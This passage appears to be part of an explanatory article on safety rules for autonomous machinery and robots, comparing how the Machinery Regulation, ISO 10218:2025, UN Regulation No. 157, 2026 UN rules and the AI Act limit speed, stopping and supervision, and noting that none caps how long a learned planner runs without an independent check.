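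The regulation has separate requirements for autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless tractor or a warehouse vehicle. The machine must work in a protected area or detect nearby people and obstacles. If it needs a remote supervisor, she must receive an accurate view of its movements and an alert to any present or impending danger that requires her to intervene. She may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, and it must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is inactive.

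That last rule prevents a machine from working unsupervised after it loses its connection, but it doesn't guarantee that the supervisor is paying attention or has time to act. If a tractor moves at 3 m/s and the supervisor takes five seconds to read an alert and press stop, the tractor travels 15 m before it starts to brake. The regulation doesn't set a minimum warning time, so the obstacle detection has to protect anyone within those 15 m.

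### What each rule limits

| Rule | Main limits | State after stopping |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | distance, speed and contact force | standstill, with or without power |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | time before the minimal risk manoeuvre, normal deceleration, speed | standstill; no movement without manual input |
| UN rules of 2026 | overall risk, which the manufacturer has to justify | stable stop; location left open |
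| AI Act, Article 14 | no numerical limit | "safe state", undefined |
| Machinery Regulation | task and movement space | no additional danger from the stop |

None of these rules limits how long a learned planner may follow a plan without an independent check. The ten-second minimum in Regulation No. 157 applies only to how long the car must wait for its driver to take over. Under the 2026 UN rules, a manufacturer might have to justify a long execution horizon in its safety case, but it chooses the value itself.

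The separation formula comes closest to such a limit. With 2 m of free space and no measurement margins, the robot in the example must react within 0.45 s. If the planner handled the stop itself, it would have to observe the person and react within that time. But if a separate laser scanner triggers the stop, the formula uses the scanner's reaction time, and the planner may follow the same plan for a minute. Such a long plan is acceptable where the danger is a collision the scanner can detect, but the scanner would not stop the arm from pouring acid into the wrong tank.
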